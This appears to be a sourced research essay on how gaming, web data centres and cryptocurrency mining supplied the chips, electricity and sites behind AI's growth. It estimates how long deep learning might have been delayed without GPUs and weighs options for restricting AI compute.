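Other companies found electricity for AI without using a web company's data centers. xAI put Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, where it needed about 300 megawatts by March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Some AI companies rent converted cryptocurrency mines. Meta's one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster occupies several of its standard data centers, rented space nearby and weatherproof tents. Web data centers gave AI developers a head start, but a company with enough money and a large power connection can now do without them.

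### How much of the industry is AI

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world's data centers used about 45 gigawatts, or 1 to 2% of all electricity. A typical new data center had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 H100s. Pilz and Heim considered it infeasible to separate AI from the rest of the industry, because one building could house both AI and other computing. Data centers used only for AI training were uncommon, and it was hard to tell an AI cluster from a general-purpose one without knowing which chips it contained.

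AI has since become a much larger part of the total. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while those focused on AI used 50% more, according to IEA figures reported by Enlit, an energy-industry publication. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers' share of data-center electricity rose from about 20% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, and expects them to use more than conventional servers in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

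An estimate based on chip sales gives a much higher share. Epoch AI took the total rated power of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and multiplied it by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other overhead, which came to about 30 gigawatts. Running all year, that would use 263 terawatt-hours, or 54% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the IEA estimates for all data centers in 2025. That share is too high, because many of the chips arrived late in the year, some were probably not yet installed, and few run at full power all the time. Gartner counts cooling separately, so its figure is too low. AI's true share in 2025 was probably between 20% and 54%.

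Even the total electricity use of data centers is uncertain. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's estimate of 485 terawatt-hours with another of 788, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Its national figures, in *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026), combine AI and conventional servers because the underlying data do not allow a separate estimate for AI.

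### Whether a building or its power is "for AI"

Large new sites are fairly easy to identify. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* used satellite images, permits and the visible cooling equipment to estimate 178 megawatts of computing hardware and 202,000 H100-equivalents at Temple. This calculation appears to assume that AI chips use all the power, although Meta designed the buildings for conventional servers too. If a third of the power went to conventional servers, Epoch's estimate of AI computing would be 50% too high. Satellite images help even less with conversions, since buildings like the five Meta emptied probably looked much the same from above before and after Meta installed GPUs.

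An inspector inside a data center could easily recognize its GPUs, liquid-cooling pipes and dense network cables, but these wouldn't show that it was used for AI, because many scientific supercomputers have them too. The inspector would also need to know what the chips were doing, since AI includes neural networks that select advertisements as well as language models. Meta uses its own AI chip, the MTIA, mainly for advertising. A limit on "AI data centers" might therefore restrict Facebook's advertising along with language models, unless the rule distinguished between them.

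Electricity is even harder to classify by use, because a company with a 30-megawatt connection can power web servers one year and GPUs the next. If a government stopped new AI sites from connecting to the grid, AI companies could convert existing data centers, as Meta did with its own, and outbid other tenants for rented space. Hospitals and small businesses that rent servers might then pay more, and AI might slow less than the government intended.

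A limit on very large sites would be more selective, because few other kinds of computing need hundreds of megawatts in one place. AI companies could respond by spreading a training run over several smaller sites, though this would slow the run somewhat. Meta is already adapting its software to train across data centers that are far apart.

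## Whether deep learning would have come later without these markets

By 2012 AI researchers could use gaming cards, supercomputing software and web companies' servers, and customers outside AI had paid for nearly all of it. AI may not have needed those customers, because computing was getting cheaper anyway and the same results might have arrived somewhat later on ordinary processors. How much later depends on how much the particular hardware mattered, and writers on AI disagree about that.

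### The falling price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that AI improved about as fast as its researchers got better computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about ten million points a second. A robot's vision program needed around 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Computers had once doubled in capacity every two years and were by then doubling every year, so he concluded that a home computer would match the brain's processing power before 2030.

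Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 money. A good desktop processor of the same year did about 2.5 trillion and cost $699. If desktop processors doubled in performance per dollar every two years, they would match the card's performance per dollar around 2030, which is still close to Moravec's date. Demand from game players therefore seems to have made this level of performance per dollar available several years earlier.

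AI programs did not automatically get more computing power as computers improved. By Moravec's account, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. Laboratories had bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. That much power cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and $1,000 in 1990. Moravec's early forecasts did not anticipate this. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought that a million-fold gap with the brain could close in ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his account of these forecasts, explains that he had first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program, which never came. His forecasts improved once he assumed that researchers would wait for prices to fall.

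Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), drew a wider conclusion from the same trend. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, methods able to use more computation had beaten methods built on human expertise, and that the ultimate reason was the falling cost of computation. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls this kind of explanation "reductive" because it leaves out the research. Sutton's essay is about which methods win in the long run, so a ten-year delay would not contradict it.

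Chess, an example both men used, shows how far specialized hardware can get ahead of the trend in ordinary computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 256 chips that only evaluated chess positions. Moravec estimated that, for chess, these chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, about 3,000 times the machine's own general-purpose power. If ordinary computers doubled in power every year, they would have needed between 11 and 12 years to catch up. Deep Fritz, a program running on a PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik nine years after Deep Blue's win. Better software helped it win while examining far fewer positions a second than Deep Blue had.

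### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave the available hardware a bigger role. She used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. Backpropagation dates from the 1960s and convolutional networks from the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, and the favored programming languages of AI, LISP and Prolog, suited rules of logic. In what Hooker calls a "hardware fluke", researchers later found that chips made for games suited neural networks.

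Moravec's own views support her argument. In 1998 he thought more specialized methods suited robots much better than neural networks did, because the brain had to work with huge numbers of slow components, while robots had fast serial processors. Although he had foreseen the growth of computing, he judged the methods by the processors of his time.

But Hooker overstates how badly those processors failed. She writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train multilayer networks on them. Banks were reading checks with Yann LeCun's convolutional networks by the mid-1990s, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers, one fewer than AlexNet, though only a thousandth as many weights. Hooker also compares Google's 16,000 processor cores with four GPUs, but the Stanford system that matched them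 used twelve, and Google's system wasted much of its capacity.

Hooker's other claim, that neural networks did not win on merit, is harder to test because, as she concedes, it is difficult to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether it would have won on chips designed for it. One reply, based on Sutton's argument, is that making good use of cheap computation is a large part of what makes a method good. If so, the hardware lottery only affected which of the methods that could use cheap computation succeeded.

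*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress, by concentrating effort on whatever existing chips do well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can influence hardware by writing programs that create a market for new designs. But before 2012, neural-network researchers bought too few chips for a large manufacturer to design one around their needs.

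### Nvidia's persistence with CUDA

Understanding AI credits three people who persisted with ideas that most colleagues doubted: Geoffrey Hinton with neural networks, Fei-Fei Li with the ImageNet collection of photographs, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with CUDA.

In March 2026, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explained why he put CUDA on all of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards, although few players would use it or pay extra for it. CUDA had rivals, but programmers choose the system that most people own, and Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce cards a year. He recalled that adding CUDA raised costs by 50% when the company's gross margin was 35%. On those figures, a card that sold for $100 and had cost $65 to make would cost $97.50 with CUDA, leaving almost no profit.

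The danger to the company was probably smaller than that. Nvidia made a record profit of about $800 million in the financial year that ended in January 2008, when cards with CUDA had been on sale for more than a year. Its share price fell by about 70% in 2008, but the whole stock market crashed that year. Still, Huang had reason to give up on CUDA. Downloads peaked in 2009 and fell for three years, and the board worried about a takeover.

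A rival might have done what Nvidia did. AMD supported the start-up PeakStream, but "was distracted with other demands, and moved on", as Jon Peddie wrote for the IEEE Computer Society. OpenCL, a rival to CUDA, was available more than two years before Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, and researchers had trained small networks on graphics cards even before CUDA. Without Nvidia's libraries and university courses, fewer people would have tried to train networks this way, which might have delayed deep learning by a few years, but hardly by a decade.

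Nvidia was not aiming its cards at neural networks. In 2009 it refused to give Hinton a free card, even though he told the company he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy them.

### An upper limit on the delay

Nobody can rerun history without GPUs, but simple arithmetic limits the answer. Suppose that GPUs did S times as much training per dollar as ordinary processors, and that processors' performance per dollar doubled every T years. Without GPUs, researchers would have had to wait for log₂(S) doublings to get the same training for the same money:

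delay ≤ T × log₂(S)

If GPUs were 8 times as good (S = 8), the wait would be three doublings, or six years with T = 2. With S = 10 it would be 6.6 years, and with S = 60 it would be 11.8. Doubling S adds T years, so even a large error in the speed-up changes the answer by only a few years.

Moravec did the same calculation in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), after the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI would advance faster if most researchers were fired and the few who remained had supercomputers. Moravec assumed that the price of computing halved every year and that 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with machines 100 times as powerful would have enough in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. The formula has the same weakness, because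 it counts only hardware and leaves out the discoveries.

Published values of S vary widely. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gives 5 to 15 for the first networks on GPUs and more than 35 by 2012. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning in Remote Sensing* (2017) reports measurements of 8.5 to 9 and some higher. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on the Lugano digit networks, gives 50 or more.

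These figures compare the speed of chips, but the formula compares speed per dollar. If a card raises the price of a PC by half and makes it 40 times as fast, S is about 27. Careful programming of the processor would lower S further. Intel's Core i7-2600K, a $317 desktop processor from 2011, had a peak speed of about 218 billion 32-bit operations a second. One of AlexNet's gaming cards had less than five times the Intel processor's peak speed per dollar.

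T is just as uncertain. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every 4 years for a quarter of a century, but that at the 2011 to 2017 rate the cheapest hardware would take 10 to 16 years to do so. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* also cites a longer-run estimate of 7.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* gives a similar rate, with processors' performance per dollar doubling every 2.32 years, or growing tenfold in about 7.7 years.

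| Assumed trend | T | Limit if S = 5 | Limit if S = 10 | Limit if S = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times cheaper every 4 years | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years | 7.1 years |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 4.6 years | 6.6 years | 11.8 years |
| Ten times cheaper every 7.7 years | 2.3 years | 5.4 years | 7.7 years | 13.7 years |
| Ten times cheaper every 10 years | 3.0 years | 7.0 years | 10.0 years | 17.8 years |
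| Ten times cheaper every 16 years | 4.8 years | 11.2 years | 16.0 years | 28.5 years |

The formula also assumes that ordinary processors would have improved as they did. PC buyers, many of whom played games, paid for much of that progress. Without PCs or graphics cards, T would have been longer and the limit would not hold.

### Neural-network chips before GPUs

The bottom rows of the table are based on the assumption that researchers would have waited decades for ordinary processors. They might instead have bought chips designed for neural networks, which companies had been selling since the late 1980s.

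Intel announced a neural network chip, the 80170 or ETANN, in 1989. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 weights, handled as electrical quantities instead of digital numbers. AlexNet's weights would have filled almost 6,000 of these chips. According to the Computer History Museum, at least one military project tried to use the chip in a missile seeker, and the columnist John Dvorak wrote that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Tech Monitor reported that a digital successor, the Ni1000, could supposedly read thousands of characters a second, compared with 10 to 100 for software on a PC.

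Some of these designs look modern. Adaptive Solutions (1991) advertised CNAPS, a digital chip that could train networks as well as run them and that customers could combine into larger systems. Each chip had 64 small processors that all followed the same instructions. In Switzerland, the MANTRA I machine did matrix operations on a grid of up to 40×40 simple processors. According to an article for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, today's accelerators use similar grids, and Google's TPU is the best-known example.

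The designs existed, but they had too few buyers. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and there were no consumer sales to help cover that cost. *Wireless Sensor Networks as Parallel and Distributed Hardware Platform* (2025) adds that many of the chips were very small and suited only particular algorithms. Mass production also improves quality. *Slowing Moore's Law* recounts that the builders of an early computer in Princeton used a radio tube that the Second World War had made common. They found that tubes made in the largest numbers were often more reliable than expensive ones sold as long-lasting.

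The special chips also lost their advantage quickly. According to *From Spin Torque Nano-Oscillators to Memristors* (2014), they could not compete with desktop computers. If PCs became ten times better per dollar every four years, a neural-network chip with a tenfold advantage would lose it in that time. Moravec recalled that special machines for robot vision usually took about five years to become usable. In 1992 he tried to run a program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and got no more than twice the speed of his desktop workstation.

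This calculation changes when ordinary processors improve slowly. If they take 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, a purpose-built chip that starts with a tenfold advantage keeps some of it for that long, so investors have much more reason to pay for one. The slow trends in the table would therefore have made purpose-built chips more likely, so waits of 16 or 28 years are not believable.

Other users of parallel processors, such as weapons laboratories, oil companies and film studios, might also have helped. But even their hardware is hard to separate from games. Intel's Xeon Phi, the accelerator in the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, was developed from a canceled graphics chip.

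### Budgets, photographs and students

A larger budget can shorten the wait. With S = 60, spending ten times as much leaves a sixfold gap and cuts the wait from 11.8 years to 5.2. AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000, so at S = 60 the same training would have needed about $60,000 worth of ordinary processors. A cluster that wasted nine-tenths of its capacity would have cost $600,000, which Google could still have afforded. In 2011 Google trained large networks on ordinary processors and set an ImageNet record. This is the best evidence against a long delay, though Andrew Ng, who took part, had already seen at Stanford what GPUs could do.

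Researchers also lacked data. In the 1990s, LeCun had too few labeled photographs to train a network like AlexNet, even if he had had faster computers. Li's group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to find and label the pictures for ImageNet. The group finished in about two years by paying workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Both the photographs and the workers came from the web, so AI's data, like its hardware, depended on markets that other people had created. CUDA, the GTX 280 and ImageNet were all available by 2009, three years before AlexNet won, which suggests that researchers needed time to combine them.

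Without cheap cards, other effects would have made the delay longer. A researcher who needed $60,000 would have had to persuade a committee to fund work on neural networks, which most experts in 2008 considered an unimportant field. Shared programs would also have spread more slowly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes Krizhevsky's code for GPUs, cuda-convnet, as the industry standard for several years. The investment that followed AlexNet's success would have come later too. Within months of its victory, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton had set up with his two students.

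A delay of roughly three to seven years seems most likely. That range corresponds to a speed-up of 5 to 10 times per dollar and assumes that the effects of larger budgets and slower adoption would have roughly canceled out. The delay could have been longer if the few researchers who still believed in neural networks had given up.

### What a government could have done in 2000

A government that wanted to delay AI in 2000 would have had little reason to look at games, because graphics chips could not yet run programs and nobody had trained a network on one. A follower of Moravec would have seen a reason to slow computing in general, but that would have harmed every other user of computers. *Slowing Moore's Law* observes that nobody had seriously tried such a policy in more than 60 years.

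With perfect foresight, officials could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as limiting gaming cards to 24-bit arithmetic, which had proved too coarse for accurate training in the 2005 experiment. Huang says the move to standard 32-bit arithmetic brought many researchers to Nvidia's chips. But the limit would also have affected games, which soon used 32 bits, and scientists, who would have lost a useful tool. Programmers could have worked around it by keeping a more precise copy of the weights elsewhere. A ban on systems like CUDA would have hurt scientists more, because Nvidia had designed CUDA for them. AI developers bought almost nothing of their own in 2000, so a government had no separate AI purchases to restrict.

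### The pace after 2012

Cheap cards probably mattered more for the pace of progress after 2012 than for the date of the breakthrough. Thompson and colleagues report that the computing used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. Most of that growth came from running more machines for longer. NoisyStudent, a 2019 image network, used about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days, while AlexNet had used two gaming cards for about as long.

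At that rate, growth would make up for a 60-fold handicap in less than two years. But the growth depended on money, and without GPUs the same computing would have cost much more. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost more than $12 million. With hardware 60 times worse per dollar, the same run would have cost over $720 million, most of the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before. OpenAI would probably have trained a smaller model or waited for cheaper chips.

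AI companies could not have stayed 60 times behind for long, because AlexNet's success gave them a reason to pay for their own chips, and Google was using its first TPUs by 2015. By 2026, spending on AI was driving the improvement in chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, faster than any chip improves. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025 doubled every 1.7 years.

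## Cryptocurrency mining as rival and supplier, 2009 to 2026

Cryptocurrencies are digital currencies that work without a central bank. Bitcoin, the first successful one, went live in January 2009. Its users' computers keep a shared list of payments, and anyone can compete to add the next block of payments in return for new coins. This competition is called mining. From 2010 miners bought graphics cards, sometimes so many that gamers and researchers could not find any. They also built sites with large power connections, and AI companies now rent some of these sites.

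### What a Bitcoin miner computes

A mining program adds a trial number, the nonce, to a summary of the new block. It runs the result twice through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit number, called a hash. The program keeps trying nonces until a hash falls below a target, which wins the miner the block. Nobody knows a shortcut, so if one hash in a million is low enough, finding one takes a million tries on average.

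After every 2,016 blocks, the software resets the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. Faster chips therefore give their owner a larger share of new bitcoins but don't increase the total. Miners kept buying faster chips because the advantage lasted only until other miners bought the same ones.

Each try takes a few thousand simple operations on 32-bit integers, mostly additions, bit rotations and logical comparisons. Many of these must run in order, but no try depends on another, so a GPU can work on thousands at once. Hobbyists released the first GPU mining programs in September and October 2010. Taylor (2017), who traced the hardware through the miners' online forums, gives these speeds:

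| Hardware | Type | Million hashes per second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-990X | Six-core processor | 33 | $999 |
| Nvidia GTX 570 | Gaming card | 155 | $349 |
| AMD Radeon HD 7970 | Gaming card | 675 | $450 |
| Board with four FPGAs | Chips that the buyer can rewire | 860 | $1,060 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | 189 single-purpose chips | 13,500,000 | $2,100 |

Single-purpose mining chips, or ASICs, arrived in January 2013. The Antminer S9, a later mining machine about the size of a shoebox, did 20,000 times as many hashes per second as the AMD card for less than five times the price. As such machines spread, the target became so hard to reach that a graphics card earned less than the cost of its electricity.

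Bitcoin mining on GPUs probably did little for AI, even though it was still happening when AlexNet appeared in 2012, because miners preferred AMD's cards while neural-network researchers were buying Nvidia's.

The switch to ASICs also shows how quickly a purpose-built chip can displace the GPU when buyers want one. Butterfly Labs, a small company in Kansas, needed about $500,000 for the masks to print its chip, and took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day. The makers of neural-network chips in the 1990s never had customers like that. Their task was also harder because researchers kept changing their networks, while a Bitcoin chip repeats one short, fixed calculation (the Butterfly Labs chip had 16 copies of the same circuit).

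### Why Ethereum stayed on graphics cards

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency launched in 2015, had a mining algorithm designed to deter the use of such chips. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, describes two ways to do this. Designers can make memory the bottleneck or make the calculation so varied that only a general-purpose processor suits it. Ethereum's designers used the first method.

Their algorithm, Ethash, uses a large table of pseudorandom data. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the table began at one gigabyte and grew by about 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks, so by 2022 it took up more than 5 gigabytes. Each try reads 128 bytes from the table 64 times, for a total of 8,192 bytes, and the location of each read depends on the result of processing the previous one. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, made at least 120 million tries a second, which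 required reading about 980 billion bytes. The card's rated memory bandwidth is 936 billion bytes per second, but miners commonly ran the memory faster than its rating. Memory therefore limited the speed, and the card's arithmetic units were mostly idle.

A company could build a chip without the parts that Ethash didn't need, but it would still have to buy fast memory. *Mining algorithms*, a page on Ethereum's website, explains that the industry had already spent billions of dollars improving memory, so a newcomer could not expect to do much better. Some companies sold ASICs for Ethereum, but these never displaced GPUs as ASICs had in Bitcoin mining.

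AI developers could reuse Ethereum miners' graphics cards, which can also multiply matrices, but not the ASICs later used to mine Bitcoin. Those ASICs can only compute hashes, so they are scrap once they stop earning money.

The rest of the mining equipment was much less useful. Bitcoin miners had worked out a cheap standard design, with five cards hanging over a motherboard and as little memory as possible. Ethereum miners built similar machines. The thin cables between the cards and the motherboard were good enough for mining, because each card receives a short block summary and only occasionally sends back an answer. Training an AI model across several cards needs much faster links.

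### The shortages of 2017 to 2018 and 2020 to 2022

Nobody recorded which cards went to miners, so Jon Peddie estimates how many did from the ratio of graphics cards to PCs. Miners buy many cards for each PC, while most gamers buy one. In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie reports that the ratio had fallen to about 34 cards per 100 PCs by 2014, then rose to as much as 70 during the mining boom of 2016 to 2018. The method can count other buyers as miners, including gamers who upgrade an old PC.

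Nvidia knew that miners were buying its gaming cards. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2022), found that mining accounted for a significant part of Nvidia's gaming revenue growth in its 2018 financial year, and that the company failed to tell investors this in two quarterly reports. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*, senior managers had wanted to sell to miners while protecting the gaming business from their demand. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, Nvidia was left with cards it couldn't sell.

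The second shortage began in 2020, when the pandemic was also disrupting supplies and people at home were buying more electronics. Ethereum's price rose from about $240 to a peak of $4,000 within a year. Peddie estimates that miners and speculators took a quarter of the mid-range and high-end cards shipped in the first three months of 2021, or about 700,000 cards worth $500 million. Cards sold on eBay for about twice their retail price. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced from October 2020 to March 2022.

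Cryptocurrency mining made GPUs scarcer and more expensive for some researchers. In February 2018 radio astronomers at Berkeley told the BBC that they could not get the latest GPUs for their search for signals from other civilizations. Colleagues building another telescope found that the price of the card they needed had risen from $500 to $1,000. These accounts don't show how common such problems were. Large AI laboratories were probably less affected, since they mostly used data-center GPUs, which few miners bought.

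The high prices did little to expand production. Dow reports in *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1’2021* that manufacturers shipped 24.4% more graphics cards in early 2021 than a year before, while the value of those cards rose by 370%. If both figures are right, the average price almost quadrupled, which is hard to reconcile with eBay prices. Even if the 370% figure is far too high, spending rose mainly because cards cost more. Peddie adds that the extra money went to dealers and speculators, not to Nvidia or AMD, so most of it could not have paid for new chip designs.

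A chip factory takes several years to build, and neither boom lasted long enough to justify one by itself. Bitcoin ASICs had reached the 16-nanometer process, one of the most advanced of the time, by mid-2015, so miners' orders added to the income of leading-edge fabs and may have helped a little to justify new ones. Over a year or two, though, mining mostly displaced other buyers, because in a shortage each wafer made into mining chips was one that another customer could not have.

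### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to sell different hardware to miners and gamers. It offered miners the CMP series, processors without a video output, which brought in about $550 million in the financial year ending in January 2022, or 2% of Nvidia's revenue. It sold gamers cards with a limiter, Lite Hash Rate (LHR), which roughly halved the speed of Ethereum mining. Nvidia introduced the limiter on the RTX 3060 in February 2021 and soon extended it to most of its newer gaming cards.

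This was a small experiment in selective restriction, because the same chip had to run games at full speed and mining at half speed. The limiter was meant to recognize the mining calculation, and games did not noticeably slow down. According to *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs*, it normally responded to algorithms such as Etchash, a close relative of Ethash, and Autolykos, which another coin used. Ethash was easy to target because it was widely used, barely changed and read memory in an unusual way.

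The limiter was selective, but miners overcame the first version within weeks. Nvidia released a stronger one in May 2021, and miners recovered part of the lost speed that summer and all of it by May 2022. They had the cards in their possession and earned more money from each one that ran at full speed. They could also buy from AMD, which did not limit mining.

Nvidia withdrew the limiter in October 2022 without announcing it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that an RTX 3080 Ti with the latest driver mined twice as fast as before, and interpreted the change as an attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* pointed out that the limiter had no purpose by then because Ethereum mining had ended.

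A limiter for AI would be harder to design. Neural networks vary much more than Ethash did, and many games now use them to sharpen images, so a chip that slowed all large matrix multiplications would slow those games too. But a company with 100,000 accelerators in known buildings can't ignore the law as easily as an anonymous miner with five cards. The failure in 2021 is evidence mainly against technical limits on hardware that millions of people own.

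### Ethereum's change of 2022 and the fate of the cards

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum ended mining. Owners of the currency now deposit coins for the right to add blocks, which takes very little computing. A week before the change, Ethereum's miners were making about 874 trillion tries a second, equal to the output of seven million RTX 3090 graphics cards. Most of the cards in use were slower, so there were probably more than seven million.

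Kiffer and colleagues tracked this computing power by measuring the sudden growth of other coins suited to GPU mining. At the peak, at least 41% of the computing power had moved to those coins. The miners who switched had to share much smaller rewards, and most left within days. Five months later, at least 12% was still in use for mining, although a given amount of work earned only about an eighth of what it had on Ethereum. Some of the remaining miners were betting that their coins would gain value, and others used the heat from their cards at home.

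Many of the remaining cards went on the second-hand market, where prices had already been falling. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched GPUs to AI and scientific computing, but both reported heavy losses. ChatGPT appeared eleven weeks after Ethereum mining ended, so millions of GPUs lost their main use just as demand for AI computing began to rise sharply. But developers of large models wanted accelerators with more memory and fast interconnects, and few had any use for old gaming cards.

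GPU mining returned on a large scale in 2026 with a coin called Pearl, and this time the miners were multiplying matrices. Pearl's promoters said that the same work could secure the currency and run AI models. Basu (2026) found in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that the network accepted matrices of random numbers, because it checked only that the multiplication was correct. The most popular mining program showed no sign of containing AI software. Basu estimated that Pearl's network had the computing power of 320,000 GPUs and used 112 megawatts of electricity.

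On the rental marketplace Vast.ai, prices for budget GPUs rose 38% in the two weeks after the mining program's release in May 2026, and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. A researcher renting one for 100 hours a month would have paid $21 instead of $15. Data-center GPUs, which miners used less, became 15% more expensive over the same period, so Basu attributed the remaining 23 percentage points of the budget-GPU increase to Pearl. Some miners used data-center GPUs too, so Pearl may also have caused part of the 15% increase. This evidence is better than any for the earlier booms, though it covers only one marketplace and a short period.

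Pearl makes it harder to restrict AI with chips that detect AI's arithmetic. A chip that slowed matrix multiplication would slow Pearl miners as well as AI developers. If the chip made an exception for Pearl, AI developers would have a reason to disguise their work as mining.

### From mines to AI data centers

Mining's larger contribution to AI was electrical power. Even when miners still used GPUs, they outgrew homes and ordinary data centers, because each card drew up to 300 watts and miners wanted as many cards as possible. They moved to warehouses with cheap industrial power, and companies with ASICs later looked for the cheapest electricity in the world. By 2024 Bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, according to researchers at Cambridge University. That is an average of 16 gigawatts, about half the power Epoch AI estimated for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

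CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. It started renting out GPUs well before Ethereum mining ended, and by the end of 2024 it operated more than 250,000 of them in 32 data centers, with about 360 megawatts of power. Most were Nvidia data-center GPUs bought for the rental business. The main thing it kept from mining was experience in running large numbers of GPUs.

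CoreWeave then became a tenant of Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that had been in bankruptcy from December 2022 to January 2024. By February 2025 CoreWeave had agreed to rent about 590 megawatts from it for 12 years, for a total of $10.2 billion. That July CoreWeave tried to buy the company for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down.

IREN, an Australian company that mined Bitcoin with cheap power in Canada and Texas, went further and began supplying computing. In November 2025 it signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft for about 200 megawatts of Nvidia GPUs in Childress, Texas. Microsoft pays IREN about $9.7 million per megawatt per year, while CoreWeave pays Core Scientific about $1.4 million. Most of the difference is the cost of the GPUs, which IREN has to buy and Core Scientific does not. Electricity and buildings are thus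 a small part of the cost of AI computing, though the GPUs cannot run without them.

The deals continued in 2026. In June the data-center developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in the Bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets and planned to turn the miner's sites into AI data centers for large cloud companies (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). In July the miner TeraWulf announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a site in Kentucky, worth $19 billion, or an average of $950 million a year (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). The site had already met local opposition.

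A mine still needs a lot of work before it can house AI. Many mines are sheds cooled by fans, with no backup power, because a miner who loses electricity for an hour loses only an hour's income. Some get cheap power by agreeing to shut down when the grid is short of electricity, which would interrupt a training run or a chatbot. AI companies need liquid cooling, generators and fast network connections, so in many places they keep little besides the land, the substation and the right to draw power. But these take the longest to get, so a converted mine can save an AI company years of waiting for a grid connection.

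Some of this capacity would have been available without miners, since utilities could have offered the same power to AI companies directly. But miners had paid for substations and signed contracts before AI companies wanted them. If new grid connections were banned, AI companies could still use mining sites, as they could older data centers, so Bitcoin miners would lose sites before AI developers ran short of power.

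## AI chips separate from graphics and scientific chips, 2015 to 2026

Bitcoin miners stopped using GPUs soon after companies began selling chips that could only compute hashes. AI developers still do most of their work on GPUs, but the ones they buy have grown steadily less like those in gaming PCs. The largest data-center GPUs are now poor at rendering game graphics, and some are poor at physics simulation too.

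### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

Google's engineers had discussed putting special chips in their data centers since 2006, but kept deciding against it because the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on spare servers. They changed their minds in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), after projecting that Google would need twice as many data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Unlike the makers of neural-network chips in the 1990s, Google had enough work of its own to justify a chip. It designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months and began using it in 2015. The first TPU only ran trained networks, and Google bought ordinary GPUs to train them.

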